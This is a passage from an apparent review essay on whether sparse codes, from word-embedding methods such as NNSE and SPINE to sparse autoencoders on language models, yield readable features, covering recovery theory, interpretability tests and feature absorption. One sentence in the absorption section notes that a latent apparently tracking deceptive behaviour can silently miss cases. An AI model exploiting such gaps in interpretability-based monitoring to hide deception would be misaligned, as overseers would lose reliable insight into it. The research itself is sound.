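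Increasing the total number of features from 16,384 to a million adds only about 200 to the estimated number of dimensions needed, while increasing the number of active features from 50 to 820 adds more than 2,000. Gemma-2-2B, the model in one of the brain-imaging studies, has 2,304 dimensions per layer, which is ample for 50 active features but probably too few for 820.

The estimate also assumes that the directions are known and well spread out. Nobody knows the directions in a real network, so a program must learn them from the same activations it must explain. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are further limited because the encoder computes each latent from a single weighted sum, without checking what the other latents already explain. Klindt and his co-authors cite their own proof that encoders of this simple form can't achieve the best possible recovery. They suggest that this could be one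 reason SAEs do not always find the same features in different models.

### A claim about data instead of memory

Sparse recovery gives the 2012 requirements a new justification. Under coverage and economy, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell called for a large stock of features with few of them active. These are also the conditions under which features can be recovered from a mixture. But they argued from what people store, while the case for sparse autoencoders rests on how often features occur in the data. For example, a sentence about pear tart involves fruit and baking but not motor racing or litigation, whatever form human memory takes.

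This version of the argument therefore needs evidence that features are sparse in text. Feature norms and recordings of neurons have little bearing on it, and it doesn't depend on the transfer premise. If people stored 700 properties with every concept, the economy premise would be false, but a token in a text might still involve only 50 of the features that a language model uses. Evidence of sparsity in text is hard to get because nobody has a list of the true features to count. The sparse fits to BERT's activations by Deng and colleagues are indirect evidence.

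Some features of text, such as formality and difficulty, are clearly not sparse, because every sentence has them to some degree. They resemble the always-present factors in the simulations by Whittington and his colleagues, where a sparsity penalty didn't help. The argument is much stronger for features such as "mentions a fruit", which are absent from most text.

### One variable per neuron, or recovery from a mixture

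Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, combine these two routes to readable dimensions in one theory. They assume that hidden "latent variables" underlie the data and that a network learns to sort the data into classes. These variables are properties of the world, unlike the latents of an SAE. If the network has at least as many neurons as there are independent ways the variables affect the classes, the best solution recovers the variables up to the linear mixing mentioned earlier, except for parts that the readout ignores.

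One theorem gives conditions under which each neuron carries exactly one variable:

- The number of neurons equals the number of variables, and all the variables matter for the classes.
- The variables are never negative. Within each class they are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare.
- The spread of the variables, measured by their entropy, is the same for every class.
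- The neurons' activity is never negative, and among equally good solutions with the same variance within classes, training finds the one with the least energy.

A single class and two variables, each with a mean and variance of 1, illustrate how the last condition works. A neuron that carries one variable has an average squared activity of 2. A neuron that carries both with weights of 0.71 has the same variance but a higher mean, so its average squared activity is 3. With weights of 0.71 and −0.71, the mean would be zero and the average squared activity only 1, so mixing would reduce activity if there were no non-negativity constraint.

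Zhou and Klindt call this model of the data sparse, but an exponential variable is almost never exactly zero. Under L0, the sparsity measure used for SAEs, every variable would be active in every item. The theorem is closer to the results on non-negativity and energy than to an argument for few active features.

They also ran simulations with five variables and five neurons to test how much each condition matters. The table shows the average match between single neurons and single variables, where 1 is perfect. The standard setting includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that replaces the penalty on energy use.

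| Change to the simulation | Match |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Neurons may have negative values | 0.968 |
| Variables correlated at 0.5 | 0.968 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |
| Variables follow a log-normal distribution | 0.668 |
| Each value has a 10% chance of a flipped sign | 0.770 |
| Each value has a 50% chance of a flipped sign | 0.049 |

Allowing the neurons' activity to be negative made little difference, but when the variables themselves took negative values, the neurons no longer matched them. In these trials, having non-negative variables therefore mattered more than constraining the neurons to be non-negative. However, this result comes from only one training procedure, and the theorem requires both conditions.

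A second theorem covers the case of more variables than neurons. The variables must be strictly sparse, with at most $k$ nonzero, and the classes must depend on them only through a smaller number of weighted sums that satisfy the spark condition. A network with at least as many neurons as sums then learns a mixture from which sparse coding can recover every variable. Zhou and Klindt offer this as an explanation for the success of SAEs.

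Unlike the usual account of superposition, the theorem places the compression in the task rather than the network, because the classes depend on only a few sums and the network has enough neurons for all of them. For networks that are too small, Zhou and Klindt prove that the best representation is generally nonlinear, so even a linear mixture of the variables is no longer guaranteed. But this proof assumes that the variables can all vary at once, which strictly sparse variables can't. Neither result covers a network with too few neurons for strictly sparse features, and real language models may be in that situation.

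Their simulation of the second theorem used 16 variables and eight neurons. A sparse decoder that knew the mixing directions recovered the variables almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear decoder captured only about half of their variation. When a program had to learn the directions itself, as an SAE does, the match was only about 0.86 with one active variable per item and clearly lower with two or three, even though the artificial data met all the conditions.

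### Tests on language models and monkeys

The true variables are unknown in real systems, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If two systems have each isolated some of the same variables in single neurons, the neurons that are easy to interpret in one should have close counterparts in the other. They measured each neuron's interpretability with an automated score, and the closeness of its counterpart by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other system.

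In four vision models, more interpretable neurons had better matches in all 12 comparisons. The pattern was weaker in three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, which processed the 100,000 most frequent words of Wikipedia one at a time. The researchers also used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, in two macaques shown the same 3,200 images. The correlation between interpretability and best match was 0.158 for the 110 neurons of one monkey ($p = 0.10$) and 0.135 for the 58 neurons of the other ($p = 0.31$). Neither correlation is statistically significant, and even if both are real, interpretability accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how well neurons match.

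The positive results have other possible explanations. A neuron with erratic activity would be both hard to interpret and hard to match, even if the more regular neurons hadn't isolated true variables. The tests also didn't vary the number of neurons, the energy cost or the sparsity of the features, so they can't show that the conditions of either theorem produced the results. And they examined single neurons, while the argument for SAEs concerns features that single neurons don't isolate.

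### Can people name a true variable?

Perfect recovery would give a dimension for each variable behind the data, but the dimensions might still not be readable, because people might not recognise the variables. To connect recovery to readability, Klindt and his colleagues assume that true features are more interpretable than combinations of them. They give the example of a neuron that responds to elephants, which is easier to interpret than one that responds to both elephants and balls.

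The assumption is plausible for objects, but it doesn't always hold. A screen makes every colour by mixing red, green and blue light, so the amounts of each are the true variables behind the picture. Yet people name yellow as readily as red, although a screen makes yellow by mixing red and green equally. The reverse can happen in text, where a real influence on word choice, such as an editor's habits or a website's page format, might have no everyday name.

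People's judgements also depend on context. Klindt and his co-authors point out that in the set "apple, orange, android", the odd one out is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. A dimension could therefore correspond to a single true variable and still confuse readers who are thinking of a different variable.

Text may not have one true set of variables. Zhou and Klindt call this the largest gap in their theory and wonder whether any amount of data could close it. Words such as "animal", "mammal" and "dog" classify the same things at different levels of generality, and it isn't obvious which level a correct code should use.

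A list of features can also leave out which ones belong together. Klindt and his colleagues give the example of a blue triangle next to a red square. If a network simply adds up its features for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", a red triangle next to a blue square produces the same sum. A sparse code could recover all four features correctly, each on a dimension that is easy to name, and still not show which shape was red.

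## Whether sparser codes are easier to read: the tests

People may not recognise the variables that a perfect sparse code would isolate, so the claim that sparser codes are easier to read has to be tested with readers. In 2012, NNSE beat SVD by 28 to 58 percentage points on word intrusion, but NNSE was non-negative as well as sparser. Researchers have since tested many other codes, though few of the comparisons vary only sparsity.

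### Longer codes for ready-made word vectors

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, wanted to make existing dense word vectors look more like the discrete classes that linguists use to describe meaning. For each dense vector $x_i$ they looked for a longer code $a_i$, along with a dictionary $D$, by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big( \lVert x_i - D a_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a_i \rVert_1 \Big) + \tau \lVert D \rVert^2.$$

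This is close to NNSE's objective, but the codes can contain negative numbers. Faruqui and colleagues also made a non-negative version, which they turned into on-off codes by replacing every positive value with 1. They used the signed codes in their readability test.

They converted four sets of vectors. The last column of the table shows the new length multiplied by the share of nonzero entries.

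| Original vectors | Original length | New length | Zeros | Active dimensions per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 270 |
| Skip-gram (word2vec) | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 240 |
| Global context | 50 | 500 | 98% | 10 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 67 |

In all four codes, only a small share of the dimensions is active for each word. But the GloVe code has almost as many active dimensions per word as the original vectors, and the multilingual code has more than its original. The figure of ten active dimensions for the global-context vectors looks doubtful, at least for common words, because Faruqui and colleagues mention three animal words that share 102 active dimensions in this code.

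The word intrusion test used the 25 dimensions with the greatest variance from each set of vectors, before and after conversion. Each question showed the four top words of a dimension and one intruder, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three judges found the intruder in 57% of the questions about dense dimensions and 71% of those about sparse ones. There were only 100 questions of each kind. If the judges' answers were so alike that they count as one person's, the gap is about two standard errors, so it is probably real.

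The top words of one sparse dimension were "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief", while those of a dense dimension from the same vectors were "see, n't, recommended, depending, part".

### SPINE

Subramanian and colleagues' method, SPINE, is an autoencoder that turns 300 dense dimensions into 1,000 sparse ones. Its activation function limits every value to between 0 and 1, so the code is non-negative. Two penalties make the code sparse. One applies when a dimension's average value over all words exceeds 0.15. The other adds up $z(1-z)$ over all values $z$ in the code. Each term is zero when $z$ is 0 or 1 and largest when $z$ is 0.5, so this penalty pushes values towards 0 or 1.

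The SPINE paper also tried an L1 penalty. At the same reconstruction error, each dimension's top words were less coherent by an automatic measure. The paper attributes this to the fact that the L1 penalty is the same whether all words use the same few dimensions or different ones. SPINE's penalty on each dimension's average value is higher when all words use the same few, which limits how many words can share a dimension.

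Subramanian and colleagues then gave online workers 300 word intrusion questions for each code, again with four top words and an intruder. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. If all three disagreed, the researchers picked one of their answers at random. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Starting vectors | Original dense code | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
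|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| word2vec | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |

Guessing would score 20% here, so the original GloVe dimensions were practically unreadable. More surprisingly, the sparse 1,000-dimensional GloVe code in the middle column scored only five points higher than the dense one, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. A sparse code can evidently still have dimensions that people can't make sense of.

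Faruqui and colleagues had reported much better scores for their method, but they tested only the dimensions with the greatest variance. Subramanian and colleagues sampled dimensions at random, and used a GloVe code with 1,000 dimensions instead of 3,000.

SPINE may lead the other sparse code partly because its settings were tuned for readable dimensions. Subramanian and colleagues chose them using an automatic measure of how well a dimension's top words fit together, which earlier researchers had found to agree with human judgements. Faruqui and colleagues had chosen the settings for their code by its accuracy on a word similarity task.

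### What changed besides sparsity

The next table lists what differed between the dense and sparse codes. The scores come from slightly different versions of the test, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Negative values in the sparse code? | Change in length | Dense score | Sparse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD and NNSE (2012) | No | None (300 dimensions each) | 46% | 92% |
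| Faruqui and colleagues | Yes | 10 to 20 times as long | 57% | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec and SPINE | No | From 300 to 1,000 | 26% | 75% |

None of these comparisons isolates sparsity, but together they narrow down the explanation. NNSE was more readable than SVD without being longer, so extra length isn't necessary. Faruqui and colleagues improved readability while allowing negative values, so non-negativity isn't necessary either. Sparsity is the only one of the three properties that changed every time. The gains were much larger in the two non-negative cases, so non-negativity may help too, but the methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

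The number of dimensions also affects readability, independently of sparsity. Subramanian and colleagues report that SPINE's dimensions became more readable when there were 2,000 or more and less readable when there were 500. They note that a code with as many dimensions as words could be one-hot, which would be perfectly readable but much worse on practical tasks.

Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, varied sparsity alone. They took three finished codes and kept only the strongest $k$ values for each word, reducing $k$ in steps from 250 to 10. The codes were an ordinary word2vec model, SPINE, and SINr, which links words that occur together, divides the resulting network into communities and uses each community as a dimension. With $k$ as low as about 50, the codes agreed with human similarity ratings about as well as before, and SINr agreed slightly better. At $k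 = 10$, all three did worse, and word2vec dropped furthest.

Guillot and colleagues tested how well the shortened codes performed but did not ask people to read them. A word intrusion test would probably not have detected the change anyway. The top words in a dimension usually have high values there, which stay the same when weaker values become zero, so the dimension keeps its top words and its word intrusion score.

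Guillot and colleagues were interested in a different kind of readability. They call it vector-level interpretability, meaning that a person can make sense of all the active dimensions of one word together. Their example is "mint" in SINr, with 100 active dimensions per word. Its three strongest dimensions have top words such as "oregano, diced", "Gibson, Ibanez" and "minted, coinages", which they connect with the herb, guitars in mint condition and the making of coins. A reader could hardly take in all 100 dimensions as quickly as these three.

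A word's description is easier to read when it has few active dimensions, almost by definition, as long as each dimension is readable on its own. Guillot and colleagues aim for about ten, a number they take from feature norms and experiments on short-term memory. They call for a test of whether people can read such descriptions. Nearly all other evidence about sparsity and readability concerns single dimensions.

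### Dense dimensions that people can read

Binder and colleagues' ratings, which can be nonzero on all 65 attributes, show that a code doesn't have to be sparse to be readable. But the researchers chose those attributes themselves, while the readability premise is about codes that a program learns without anyone assigning the meanings beforehand.

In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (2017), Park, Bak and Oh made learned dense vectors more readable by rotating them. The gain must come from the choice of axes, because rotation changes nothing else. Psychologists have long used rotation to make the results of factor analysis easier to interpret, and they have standard rules for choosing one. Quartimax, for example, maximises

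$$\sum_i \sum_j b_{ij}^4,$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the value of item $i$ on dimension $j$ after rotation. For an item at (1, 0), the fourth powers add up to 1. For the same item turned by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71), they add up to only 0.5. The rule therefore favours axes on which each item has a few large values and many small ones.

After such a rotation, hardly any value is exactly zero, so L0 is as high as before. Dimensions can therefore be readable without exact zeros. Sparsity in a looser sense could still matter, because a quartimax rotation concentrates each word's weight on fewer dimensions, which would raise a graded measure such as $S$ while leaving L0 unchanged. The L1 penalty in NNSE favours similar axes and also sets the small remaining values to zero. Rotation can't undo superposition, though, because that requires a longer code.

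### How a language model grades a latent

Researchers began training SAEs on language models in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives DNA sequences and legal terms as examples of what these early latents responded to. An SAE's latents differ from a model's own neurons in the sparsity, length and axes of the code, so comparing the two can't show which difference made the latents readable.

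To score a latent automatically, a language model answers questions about it, using a description that a model has written from examples. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three kinds of question:

- Simulation: the model predicts how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation with its real activity. This is expensive to compute.
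- Detection: the model sees several passages and has to identify the ones in which the latent is active somewhere.
- Fuzzing: each passage has certain tokens marked. In some passages these are tokens that activate the latent, and in others they are not. The model has to identify the correctly marked passages.

Researchers often summarise the answers to detection or fuzzing questions as an AUROC, the probability that the grader ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

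A low score doesn't always mean the latent is hard to understand, because the language model may have described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a paper from EleutherAI, argues that the usual method doesn't separate the readability of the latent from the quality of its description. It proposes tests that need no description and compares the results with human judgements.

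A high score can also mislead when a test uses equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, because latents are rarely active in ordinary text. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, of which 50 are active per token, the average latent is active on about 0.3% of tokens. Suppose a grader uses a latent's description to correctly classify 90% of the tokens where it is active and 90% of those where it is inactive. The grader would score 90% on the balanced test. But in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, it would pick out about 275 of the 305 active tokens and nearly 10,000 inactive ones, so fewer than 3% of its picks would be right. The description "fruit" could score well on a balanced test even if the latent were active only for tropical fruit.

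Other SAE tests also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests. Two of them, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, delete latents and measure the effect on a classifier. Both failed several checks at their usual settings, and Chanin recommends against using them to evaluate SAEs. Much of the evidence for and against signed latents comes from tests of this kind, so that evidence is weaker than it looked. The remaining tests varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE, and distinguished between SAEs less well, than researchers had assumed.

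### Changing only the number of active latents

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, came close to isolating the effect of sparsity. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents each on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and varied how many latents could be active. They used both TopK SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs, which fix only the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens. In both designs, SAEs with 32 active latents tended to get higher detection scores than those with 128, so the sparser codes had more readable dimensions.

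But the researchers also trained a third kind of SAE, HierarchicalTopK, whose score was almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32. An ordinary TopK SAE with 128 active latents only has to reconstruct the activation well from all 128 together. The hierarchical version must also do so from its strongest latent alone, its strongest two, and so on. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents, it minimises the average error over all these sizes:

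$$\frac{1}{128} \sum_{j=1}^{128} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2.$$

This training encourages the strongest latents to be useful without the others. An ordinary SAE can instead spread one piece of information over several latents that work only in combination. Balagansky and colleagues found a sign of this: the dictionary directions of the weaker active latents grew more similar in ordinary TopK SAEs but less similar in the hierarchical SAE.

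L0 alone therefore doesn't determine readability, even in SAEs of the same length trained on the same activations. But this result doesn't show that readability is independent of sparsity. The hierarchical SAE was trained with budgets as small as one latent, so training strongly favored using few latents, even though the SAE could later use 128. Both settings are also very sparse, at 0.05% and 0.2% of all latents. The scores come from a language model, and Balagansky and colleagues say that studies with people are needed.

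In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) changed L0 by combining eight SAEs into one long code. In "naive bagging", the eight differ only in their random starting values. In "boosting", each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. For comparison, they trained a single expanded SAE with as many latents as the ensemble. The table gives the average automatic interpretability scores.

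| Language model | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.714 | 0.738 | 0.863 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.852 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.814 |

The differences are slight, except for boosting on GELU-1L, a one-layer model. The more relevant comparison is with the single SAEs that make up the ensembles. Gadgil and colleagues report that the ensembles scored at least as well as these SAEs, although the ensembles had a larger total L0. They conclude that total L0 is not a reliable proxy for interpretability in ensembles.

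In naive bagging, joining eight codes leaves each latent active on the same tokens as before, so the ensemble's average readability score has to be about the average of the eight separate scores. But joining them also multiplies the number of active latents a person would have to look through for one token, many of them near-duplicates, which makes the whole description harder to read.

### Readable latents from a random network

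Heap and colleagues asked whether automatic scores reveal anything about what a language model has learned. They trained TopK SAEs, with 32 latents active per token, on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for versions of the models that had learned little or nothing. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training.

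Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and answered the fuzzing questions. For the largest Pythia model, the resulting curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, so a researcher could not have used these scores alone to tell which version was trained.

Trained and randomised models were easier to tell apart when they were small, with the randomised versions scoring lower. This fits a 2023 result from Bricken and colleagues, in which automatic scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also mention a study by Karvonen and colleagues of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because it is sparse to begin with. A word like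 "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare.

A random network can pass this structure on. Each token still has its own embedding, even if that embedding is random, and the random layers don't erase the differences between tokens. An SAE can then find latents that each respond to a single token, which are very easy to describe because the description is just the token.

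Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how a latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The two kinds of SAE therefore differed, but the interpretability score did not reflect the difference.

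Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, call this a "dead salmon" experiment, after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a dead fish seemed to show brain activity. They take it as a sign that descriptions of SAE latents may not reflect what happens inside a model. The comparison fits only in part, because the salmon's activity was statistical noise, while a latent in a random transformer does respond to its token. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may describe a random network correctly, since even such a network does something simple with its input.

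These results damage the readability premise less than they first appear to. The SAEs on random networks had sparse codes and readable latents, as the premise predicts. But the results show that being able to read a latent does not mean the model learned that feature.

A control condition in the same study is a more serious problem for the premise. Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but fed it a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so "dog" had no consistent embedding. The SAEs again had 32 active latents per token, but their interpretability scores were near chance. Sparsity therefore doesn't make a code readable if the data behind it have no consistent features.

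### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. They froze the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder weights in another. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 80 to 320 active latents per token.

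| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations captured | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The soft-frozen version matched full training on interpretability, but it is a weaker control than its name suggests, because its decoder directions can still learn a good deal. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any particular feature. A direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with that feature. This objection doesn't apply to the completely frozen decoder, although its encoder could still learn when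 to activate each latent.

They also tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Sparse recovery theory puts the number of dimensions needed at roughly $K \ln(N/K) \approx 102$, so the task was close to the limit. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three, but still captured about 67% of the variation in the data. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. An SAE can be exactly as sparse as the true code and reconstruct the data fairly well, but still have the wrong dimensions.

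Human labels may provide a better test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses two sets of images with labelled concepts. It reports that two measures of how consistently a latent responds to one kind of thing hardly distinguished SAEs trained on CLIP, a vision model, from an untrained SAE or random activations. Scores that matched latents to the labelled concepts did distinguish them. Researchers rarely have such labels for text, and label-based scores would miss a latent for a concept nobody had labelled.

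### Sparse attention and sparse weights

Researchers have also tested whether sparse attention and sparse weights make networks easier to understand. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister et al., 2021) found little evidence that the few tokens a text classifier attends to under sparse attention are the words that explain its answer. Attention works on internal representations, and the one at a word's position already contains information from other words, so many words can influence the answer even when the model attends to only a few positions.

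Sparse weights are meant to make the connections between units readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with most weights set to zero. They could trace how these models performed simple tasks through fewer connections than in ordinary transformers, though the sparse models were somewhat less capable. This is evidence that sparse connections make a computation easier to follow, but the study didn't test whether a word or token is easier to read when few of its dimensions are active.

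## How the demand for sparsity can distort the features found

Heap and colleagues found readable latents even in randomised language models, so a latent can be readable without representing anything a model has learned. A stronger objection is that training for sparsity can itself produce latents that don't match the model's features. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) favours accurate reconstruction of activations and few active latents, and merging or dividing features sometimes improves one or the other.

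### When a specific latent absorbs a general one

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies hierarchical features, where the specific feature never occurs without the general one. For example, the word "short" starts with S, but so do many other words.

Suppose the general feature occurs alone 80% of the time it is present, and with the specific feature the other 20%. The table compares two codes.

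| | Active latents, general feature alone (80%) | Active latents, both features (20%) | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "starts with S" | "starts with S" and "short" | 1.2 |
| Absorption | "starts with S" | "short" | 1.0 |

Both codes reconstruct the activations perfectly, because in the second one the "short" latent's decoder direction is the sum of the two features. The second code is sparser, so training favours it. But the latent that a reader would label "starts with S" no longer activates on "short". Chanin et al. call this feature absorption.

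Absorption can also develop gradually. Let $f_1$ be the direction of the general feature, $f_2$ that of the specific one, and $\delta$ the share of $f_1$ that the specific latent has absorbed. When both features are present with a strength of 1, the general latent has the value $1-\delta$, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The error is zero for every $\delta$, while the average L1 penalty is $1.2 - 0.2\delta$, so each small step towards full absorption lowers the loss. The "short" latent's direction also gets longer as it absorbs more. If training keeps every decoder direction at length 1, the latent's value must rise to 1.41 instead, and the average penalty under full absorption is 1.08, still below the 1.2 without absorption.

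Non-negativity doesn't prevent this, since neither code has a negative value. The cause is co-occurrence, as in the rotation example with two features that always occur together. The specific feature never appears without the general one, so the data also lack one of the combinations that Dorrell and colleagues' theorem requires.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with four features. The general feature was present in 25% of items and the specific one in 5%, which gives the same 80:20 split. When the features were independent, an SAE recovered all four. When the specific feature occurred only with the general one, its latent absorbed the general feature, while the two unrelated features were unaffected. When the specific feature occurred alone in 5% of its appearances, absorption was partial, and the general latent's value fell from 1 to 0.67 when both features were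 present. A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption without any L1 penalty, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another feature.

### How often absorption happens in language models

The researchers looked for absorption in real models by studying features for a word's first letter, because they could check the right answer for every word. They tested hundreds of published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and trained their own for two smaller models. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to recognise a feature in the activations. No SAE's first-letter latents did as well as the probes.

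One SAE had a latent that was active for most tokens starting with S but not for "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the main latent's direction, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that feature. Switching it off harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. The model was therefore using a common signal for words starting with S, which the SAE had divided between two latents.

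Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate varied widely between letters and rose as the codes became sparser or the dictionaries larger. An unreviewed replication by the blogger kubadvorak, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, reports an average rate of 3.2% for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Rates ranged from 12.7% in an SAE with 22 active latents per token to 1.0% in one with 445.

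These rates are the share of words for which the probe recognised the first letter, all the main latents were inactive, and a single other latent clearly supplied the signal instead. They exclude partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents, so the true rate is probably higher. The benchmark paper *SAEBench* (2025) instead uses a graded absorption score. If the main latents supply 30% of the signal for a letter and absorbing latents supply 70%, the word scores 0.7.

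Even a 3% rate of exceptions matters if the exceptions are unpredictable. Chanin and his co-authors give the example of a latent that appears to track deceptive behaviour but fails to activate in some cases because a more specific latent has absorbed them. Word intrusion, which uses only a latent's top words, can't reveal such gaps. Feature norms have similar gaps, but readers can fill them in from common knowledge.

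Most of this evidence comes from spelling, which may not be typical. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts. The simulation suggests that absorption should occur wherever features form a hierarchy, as "noun" and "dog" do.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Lepori and colleagues used to predict brain responses, are designed to counter absorption by requiring each nested group of latents to reconstruct the input without the later ones. Suppose the first group contains the general latent and the second adds the specific one. With separate latents, the first group misses only the specific feature, in 20% of cases, so its average squared error is 0.2. With absorption, the general latent is inactive in those cases, so the first group misses both features and the error rises to 0.4.

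Absorption still reduces the average number of active latents by 0.2, but it now adds 0.2 to the error. If the errors of both groups count equally, separate latents give a lower loss when the L1 penalty $\lambda$ is below 1.

In a simulation in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features. The Matryoshka SAE keeps sparsity as a goal but adds a second requirement. This requirement does not prevent absorption when the general and specific latents are in the same group.

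The early groups of a Matryoshka SAE may also have too few latents for the number of features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies SAEs with this problem, which mix correlated features because they can't represent each one separately. The first group of a Matryoshka SAE is itself a small SAE, so it could mix features in the same way.

### Splitting in larger dictionaries

Larger dictionaries tend to divide features more finely. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with two latents for words starting with L, one for upper case and one for lower case. They consider this kind of feature splitting harmless, because both latents are easy to recognise and a reader can combine them. Absorption is an uneven form of splitting, in which one latent fires on most of a feature's cases and more specific latents fire on the exceptions.

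The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent splitting, because it counts only active latents. Replacing one latent with two that are never active together leaves L0 the same and may improve the reconstruction. An SAE with one latent for every distinct activation would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, but related items would share no latents, as in a one-hot code.

Latents can also merge several properties. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) trained a smaller SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. The smaller SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". A single latent for Einstein is sparser than separate latents for his properties, but it doesn't show what he has in common with other scientists.

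The same researchers moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some added information the smaller SAE lacked, while others were variants of latents it already had. They concluded that SAEs don't find a unique and complete list of basic features. An "Einstein" latent isn't necessarily wrong, since a language model may well represent him as an individual, but sparsity can't determine which level of description the model uses.

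### Description length in place of sparsity

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose judging SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the activations to a given accuracy. This measure also accounts for dictionary size, because a larger dictionary needs longer labels to identify its features.

Suppose two SAEs reconstruct equally well. One has 16,384 latents, of which 50 are active, and the other has 1,048,576, of which 45 are active. Identifying an active latent takes 14 bits in the first SAE and 20 in the second. If the strength of each activation takes another 8 bits, the totals are

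$$50 \times (14 + 8) = 1{,}100 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 45 \times (20 + 8) = 1{,}260.$$

The larger dictionary has a lower L0, but the smaller one has a shorter description length. When Ayonrinde and his co-authors tried their method on images of handwritten digits, the best features were line segments, rather than whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

Description length doesn't automatically prevent absorption, however. In the simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the general feature was present in 25% of items and the specific one in 5%. With the entropy formula $H(p)$ used earlier for neurons, recording which of the two latents are active takes

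$$H(0.25) + H(0.05) \approx 1.10 \text{ bits}$$

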